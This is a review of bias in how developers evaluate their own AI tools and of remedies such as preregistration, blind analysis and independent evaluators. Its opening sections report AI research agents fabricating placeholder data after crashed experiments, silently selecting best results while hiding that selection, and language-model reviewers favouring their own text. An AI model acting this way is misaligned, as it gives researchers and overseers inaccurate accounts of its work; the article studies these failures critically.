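Language models often judge the output too, and did so at least in part for five of the ten systems that Ding and colleagues list as representative. The AI Scientist and its successor run an automated reviewer on their own papers to decide which results to keep. This is risky because other studies that Ding and colleagues cite found that language models give higher ratings to text they recognise as their own and reward confident overclaiming. An automated reviewer can therefore miss the same faults as the system it reviews, much as a developer may overlook the faults in a favourable result.

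AI research agents can also turn a failed experiment into a published result. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) describes earlier studies of execution logs in which agents generated placeholder data after their experiments crashed, then continued as if the analysis had succeeded.

In a larger test from October 2026, nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems. A language model judge passed only 21 of the 135 resulting papers on integrity. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) then checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agents' files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. Outright cheating, such as leaking test data, was very rare.

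The pass rate depends heavily on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second language model grade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as the first. The errors are also only indirect evidence of verification bias, because a number from the wrong run can make a method look better or worse.

The agents' behaviour in InnovationEval, a test that the research group Epoch AI published in the same month, was closer to the bias in papers by people. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each data set. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. Little of the reported improvement remained once the evaluators removed the selection that the task did not allow.

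## Which practices reduce the bias, and is there evidence that they work?

If honest researchers favour their own tools without noticing, urging them to be more honest will not help much. Most proposed remedies instead take decisions away from developers or make them decide before they know the results. Researchers have recommended these remedies far more often than they have tested them. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) say in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that few of the many existing resources for evaluating AI come with evidence that they are usable or effective in practice.

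### Committing to benchmarks and metrics in advance

The easiest remedy is for developers to publish a dated note before the final comparison, stating which benchmarks, metric and time limit they will use and how they will count crashes. This stops them from afterwards picking whichever combination made their tool look best. In the earlier example of two equally good verifiers and 20 benchmarks, it reduces the chance of a table with four wins out of four from almost 100 per cent to about 6 per cent.

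The developers lose some flexibility. If a benchmark turns out to be faulty, they have to explain why they dropped it and show the results with and without it. They can still commit to benchmarks they already expect to suit their tool.

There is little evidence that such a commitment is enough. Some users of Dau and colleagues' time-series archive broke their informal pledge to test on every data set. A public note is harder to ignore than a private pledge, but only if reviewers compare it with the finished paper.

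### Reporting a whole suite

Developers who report every benchmark in a public suite cannot pick only those that favour their method, but running the full suite can take a lot of computing time. In VNN-COMP, the time limits for each benchmark normally add up to no more than six hours, so running one tool on the 24 benchmarks of the 2026 regular track takes up to 144 hours, or six days on one machine. Adding five rival tools raises this to 36 days. A laboratory can split the work across several machines, but a student with only one may be unable to run it all.

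The best evidence for this practice comes from the forecasting study by Roque and colleagues, who estimated that using six data sets instead of three cuts the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40 per cent. They re-sorted existing results rather than having researchers change how they worked, so the figure is an estimate of what fuller reporting could achieve. Someone must also choose the suite, and that choice can affect the result. In 2026, the benchmarks added by a vote were enough to change who won VNN-COMP.

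### Equal tuning, and help from the rivals' authors

An equal tuning budget gives every tool the same number of trial settings or the same hours of computing, so developers can't tune their own tool and leave the others on defaults. The computing required grows with the number of rivals. If developers try 20 settings of their own tool and run each of five rivals once, they need 25 runs, but trying 20 settings of all six tools takes 120.

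Giving every method an equal tuning budget has the most direct evidence of any practice a single team can adopt, because other researchers have repeated published comparisons with fairer tuning and obtained different results. Most of the reported advantage of new optimisers over AdamW disappeared when the comparisons were repeated this way. On The Well, trying a few dozen settings turned a neglected baseline into the strongest one on most tasks. Even with equal budgets, however, developers know which 20 settings of their own tool are worth trying but may have to guess for a rival tool.

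Researchers can reduce that gap by asking a rival method's authors for help. Weber and colleagues suggest that a neutral team can involve the original authors, so that each method runs under the best conditions, and should report which authors declined. Asking takes weeks, and some authors will not reply. Authors may also tune their tools to the test problems, which makes the tools look better than they would on new problems.

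Indirect evidence suggests that help from a method's authors matters. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, by Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, cites a 2019 study in which Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers by writing the code himself. He succeeded with 63.5 per cent, and the figure rose to 84 per cent after he contacted the authors. If a skilled outsider fails that often without help, a team that tests a rival's method unaided will sometimes blame the method for its own mistakes. Raff's study was not a controlled experiment, though, and authors whose methods work well may have been more willing to answer him.

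### Showing several defensible analyses

Once a team has run every tool, it can recalculate the ranking in minutes with a different timeout penalty, a different averaging method or a shorter time limit. Readers can then see whether the winner depends on any of those choices, and if it doesn't, they need not worry about why the team preferred one metric.

Publishing more than one ranking takes almost no computing, but it can leave the developers without a clear headline. Nießl and colleagues produced 288 rankings from one study, which shows how much this practice can reveal. VNN-COMP's organisers published two rankings in 2025.

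The value of reporting alternative analyses depends on which alternatives developers choose. They could show ten analyses that differ in trivial ways and all favour their tool, which would make the result look more robust than it is. They should at least vary how they treat unsolved instances and which benchmarks they use, since these choices are known to matter most for verifiers.

### Blind analysis: a worked case

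In a blind analysis, one person runs the methods and replaces their names with codes. A second person analyses the results without knowing which code belongs to which method. The analyst can still choose a poor statistical test, but not because it favours the new method.

Sigweni and Shepperd (2015), in *Using Blind Analysis for Software Engineering Experiments*, tried blind analysis on four methods for estimating how much work a software project will take. Three of them base the estimate on similar past projects. Sigweni had invented one of these, FSW, which gives each feature of a project its own weight when judging similarity. Its closest rival, FSS, either uses a feature or ignores it, while ordinary case-based reasoning weights all features equally. The fourth method always predicts the average effort.

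The two researchers divided the work as follows:

1. Sigweni chose the four methods.
2. Martin Shepperd chose the data, 405 Finnish software projects, without knowing what the methods were. This prevented either of them from matching the data to a method.
3. Sigweni ran the methods, recorded the size of each error and labelled the methods PS1 to PS4. He passed on only the errors, because a method that makes the same prediction every time would have been easy to recognise from its predictions.
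4. Shepperd analysed the errors, and Sigweni then revealed the names.

| Method | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| FSW (the new method) | 702 | 1,912 |
| FSS | 761 | 2,147 |
| Case-based reasoning | 1,173 | 2,646 |
| Average effort | 3,580 | 4,439 |

FSW had the smallest errors, but Shepperd tested whether its lead over FSS could be due to chance. He compared medians, mainly because that is common practice. The p-value was 0.954, well above the usual significance threshold of about 0.05, so the two researchers concluded that they could not call the new method superior on these data.

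They then repeated the test with 20 per cent trimmed means, which are averages taken after discarding the largest fifth and the smallest fifth of the values. This is also a respectable choice, and it gave a p-value close to zero. The same errors therefore supported "no difference" under one standard test and "significantly better" under another.

Ties can cause such a contradiction even when both calculations are correct, and the data contained many ties. Suppose that on ten projects the new method's error differs from the old one's by −300, −200, −150, −100, 0, 0, 0, 0, 50 and 100. The median difference is 0. The trimmed mean, which drops two values at each end and averages the other six, is about −42, in favour of the new method. In the real data the trimmed difference was 65 units of effort, about 1 per cent of the average project's total, so the new method's advantage was small even under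 the favourable test.

Shepperd also had to decide how to correct for six comparisons, whether to use a one-sided test and which of several robust tests to apply. An analyst who knew that a colleague had invented PS2 could have made each of these decisions in PS2's favour without breaking any rule.

The procedure needs a second person but hardly any extra time or computing. It is not known whether it changes results. Sigweni and Shepperd admit that "there is no control and n = 1", and that beyond showing blinding to be practical, their case rests on advocacy. Nobody analysed the same errors with the method names visible, so Shepperd might have chosen medians anyway. A convincing trial would give the same results to many analysts, show the real method names to only half of them, and compare how often each half judged the new method best.

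Blinding also comes late in the process. Sigweni ran his own method and its rivals, so he could have tuned them unequally before Shepperd saw any results. In a comparison of verifiers, the codes might not hide which tool is which, since an expert could recognise a tool from the kinds of network on which it crashes. Shuffling the tools' names separately for every instance is one way to prevent this. The analyst can then write and test the scoring program on realistic results, and apply it unchanged to the correctly labelled ones.

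### Neutral comparisons

Under the practices described so far, developers still control the evaluation of their own methods. In a neutral comparison, people who developed none of the tools being compared make nearly every choice. The main drawback is the work of installing, learning and running many unfamiliar programs.

There is good evidence that neutral comparisons give different results. The new methods that Buchka and colleagues studied outperformed competing methods far less often in neutral comparisons than in the papers that introduced them. Publication bias explains an unknown part of that gap, but a reader who waits for a neutral comparison will often reach a different conclusion.

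Neutral evaluators may avoid the bias but introduce errors by misusing an unfamiliar tool. Many of the failures in König and colleagues' comparison were software errors that the tools' developers could probably have fixed. It would help to let developers check their own tool's installation before the final run, provided the evaluators invite all the developers to do so and keep the test instances hidden.

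Evaluators can also have interests in the outcome. A team that sells or studies combinations of tools benefits if no single tool performs best, and a critic benefits from a dramatic failure. Readers can allow for these interests if the evaluators declare them.

The lack of credit is harder to fix. Both Boulesteix and colleagues and the benchmark developers interviewed by Li and colleagues described it. Few people will choose to test ten old verifiers carefully as long as that work may not earn a publication and a new verifier does.

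A public body can do this work without needing credit for it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme to test AI models that developers volunteer. The developers have never seen the test data, so they cannot train on them. NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral third party that supplies the data, metrics and scoring. The programme covers AI models rather than the tools for verifying them, though verifiers could be tested the same way. It was still in its initial phase in July 2026. Participation is voluntary, so developers who expect a bad result can stay away.

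### Preregistration and review before the results

Researchers preregister a study by filing their hypothesis and analysis plan in a public registry before they collect the data, which limits what they can change after seeing it. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study even if the result is disappointing. Both practices take time at the start, and reviewers of a registered report may ask for changes before the experiment is run.

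*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but in 44 per cent of the registered reports.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had begun to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 (8 per cent) did.

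Neither study was an experiment. Psychologists may choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt, which would lower the reports' success rate even if ordinary papers were unbiased. In medicine, patients in later trials probably received better standard care, so a new drug had less room to improve on it. The practices probably still account for some of each difference, because both differences are so large.

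The same practices may do less for AI research. In a drug trial, researchers file their plan before the patients' results exist. Developers of a verifier can run a public benchmark overnight, see that their tool wins and then register the plan. They also keep changing their software, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a trial.

Many AI papers do not state a hypothesis that researchers could preregister. Gundersen reports in *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity* that only 6 per cent of papers at top AI conferences explicitly stated their research question and only 5 per cent stated a hypothesis. This is a minor obstacle for papers that introduce a verifier, since "our tool will solve more of these instances than the listed rivals" can serve as the hypothesis. A more serious problem is that researchers can easily see their tool's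 results before they register that hypothesis.

Developers could reduce the bias by registering the finished tool along with the study plan and having somebody else generate new test instances afterwards. VNN-COMP's organisers already do something similar by drawing instances with a new random seed. If a journal also accepted the paper before the draw, the developers would get a publication even if their tool lost, which would remove one of the main reasons for making sure that it wins.

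Preregistration seems to be rare in AI evaluation. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) recorded details of 635 benchmarks, including any link to a preregistered plan, and found no such links. Most of their information came from existing databases that may not have collected these links, so they could have missed a few plans.

### Sharing code and data

Developers who publish their code and data can still make biased choices, but other people can find those choices and try different ones. Sharing takes some effort, and it may be impossible if the data are private or a component needs a commercial licence.

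Gundersen and colleagues tested how much sharing helps outsiders to reproduce AI research. They took the ten most cited experimental papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. The team excluded eight of the 30 because it could not obtain the necessary data or hardware, and spent at most 40 hours on each of the other 22.

| What the original authors had shared | Papers | Reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result |
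|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The team fully or partly reproduced 86 per cent of the papers with code and data, compared with 33 per cent of those with only data. But the sample is tiny, and if sharing code made no difference, a gap at least this wide in either direction would appear about 6 per cent of the time. Researchers who publish their code may also be more careful, so shared code may not explain the whole gap.

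The definition of success was generous too. A paper counted as reproduced if every experiment the team completed agreed with the original, and for one paper the team completed only one experiment out of ten. In three other studies that Gundersen and colleagues cite, researchers could repeat only 25, 26 and 32 per cent of their samples with the original authors' code, so shared code often fails to run or gives different results.

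Untidy or incomplete code did not seem to prevent reproduction as long as people could read it, but the team could not reproduce either of the two papers that shared only compiled programs. It also could not reproduce any of the five papers whose described data did not match the version available online. Developers of verifiers should therefore publish the exact network and property files, because a name such as "MNIST classifier" could refer to hundreds of different networks.

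A comparison can be reproducible and still unfair. If developers tuned only their own tool, anyone who reruns their scripts will get the same biased results. Shared code helps because outsiders can change the benchmarks, settings or metric, as Nießl and colleagues did when they took two papers and ran each one's method on the other's tests.

### Checklists and standard records

Authors who fill in a reporting checklist state certain facts, such as how they divided their data. This limits what they can leave out but not what they can choose. The checklist takes a few hours at most to fill in.

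REFORMS is a checklist for scientists who use machine learning. According to *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on its 32 items. One of its main targets is leakage, which happens when the data used to test a program overlap with, or closely resemble, the data used to train it. One paper reported that a program could predict hit songs with 97 per cent accuracy, but the result was due to leakage. The checklist's developers had earlier found that leakage affected hundreds of papers. They describe a checklist as "far from enough" to solve the field's problems.

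There is more evidence about the conferences' own checklists than about REFORMS. Gundersen and colleagues cite a study by Pineau and colleagues, who found that more authors shared their code after two leading conferences introduced a checklist. Sharing was already becoming more popular, so the checklist may explain only part of the increase. The conferences encourage authors to share code but do not require it, and in another study only 46 per cent of papers reported sharing it. None of this shows that checklists make the reported results less favourable to the authors' methods.

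A checklist can do harm if people treat it as proof of quality. For example, Athalye and colleagues listed signs of a flawed defence, and later researchers used the list as a complete test.

*Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel and colleagues, describes a system designed to avoid extra paperwork. The system collects published results automatically, puts them into one format and marks what is missing. By mid-2026 it held about 102,000 results for 5,816 AI models. In 96.5 per cent of cases, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answer. For 180 combinations of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had published results. The outsiders' records contained 16.6 per cent of the basic settings on average, compared with none in the developers' records.

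Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 per cent of the combinations, so readers could seldom compare a developer's score with anyone else's. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the system's 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Reuel and colleagues did not work out which score was right, and some differences that large are expected by chance on small benchmarks.

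Developers using the system can choose whatever tests they like and receive no grade. Its creators want to make reporting choices visible to readers, not to enforce a standard. The policy specialists and engineers they interviewed mostly liked the system, but it is not yet known whether it improves reporting.

### Independent evaluators

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern companies that build large AI models. These companies have the same advantage as the developers of a verifier, since they decide which safety tests to run and what to publish. An independent evaluator can take over some of those decisions, depending on the arrangement. *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, lists possible uses of outside assessors that include confirming a developer's existing evaluations and contributing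 independent methods. If an assessor only confirms existing evaluations, the company still chooses the tests.

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. For example, people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recommend this rule in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They also cite AEF-1 for reports that developers have withheld information from evaluators and demanded results at very short notice.

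They go on to propose a whole system of licensed evaluators. Several parts of it apply the practices described above:

- The evaluator records a plan before testing, including the question, the version of the system and the methods, and later justifies any change.
- The report separates planned tests from anything the evaluator tried afterwards.
- "Insufficient evidence" is a valid finding, so a company cannot pass by withholding information.
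- Companies pay into a common fund, and an administrator who answers to neither side assigns the evaluator.
- Evaluators earn the same whether the result is good or bad, and get no bonus for finding more faults.

The rules on payment address a known failure. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. An AI company that picks its own evaluator can do the same. The last rule guards against the opposite bias, which critics who re-test other people's methods may also have.

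Such a system would be expensive, and most of the institutions it needs do not exist. It therefore has no track record, and the case for it rests on comparisons with finance, medicine and forensic science. The four people who proposed it all belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they could benefit if governments adopted it.

Some governments have already begun to introduce independent evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues report that a California law of September 2026 lets organisations apply for official status as evaluators but does not require companies to use them. Illinois will require large AI developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028. Also in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and a dispute soon followed over what the evaluators could publish.

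Evaluators who work inside a company see more, but the company may also gain more influence over them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine their independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues that evaluators who depend on somebody else's computers, data and permission may be unable to repeat a test or continue it later, even if they have no stake in the result.

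Skilled evaluators are also scarce. Kalkar and colleagues say that the few who exist share friends, career paths and assumptions with staff at the companies they examine. Rules about shareholdings do not remove the sympathy this creates, and the researchers admit that nobody yet knows how to measure it.

### A checklist for reading a paper that introduces a verifier

A result can be right even if one of these questions goes unanswered, but if several do, there is good reason to wait until someone else has tested it.

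- Did the authors give a reason for their choice of benchmarks that does not depend on how their tool performed? If they used part of a public suite, where are the other results?
- Does the metric count timeouts and crashes, and would the same tool win with a longer or shorter time limit?
- Do the tables separate proofs from counterexamples?
- Did the authors include the strongest current rival and a very simple baseline?
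- Who chose the rivals' settings, and did every tool get comparable hardware and tuning?
- How many versions of the new tool did the authors try, and did they test the final one on instances they had not used during development?
- How would anyone have noticed a false proof?
- Can outsiders download readable code, the exact networks and properties, and the result for every instance?
- Has anybody without a stake in the tool repeated the comparison?
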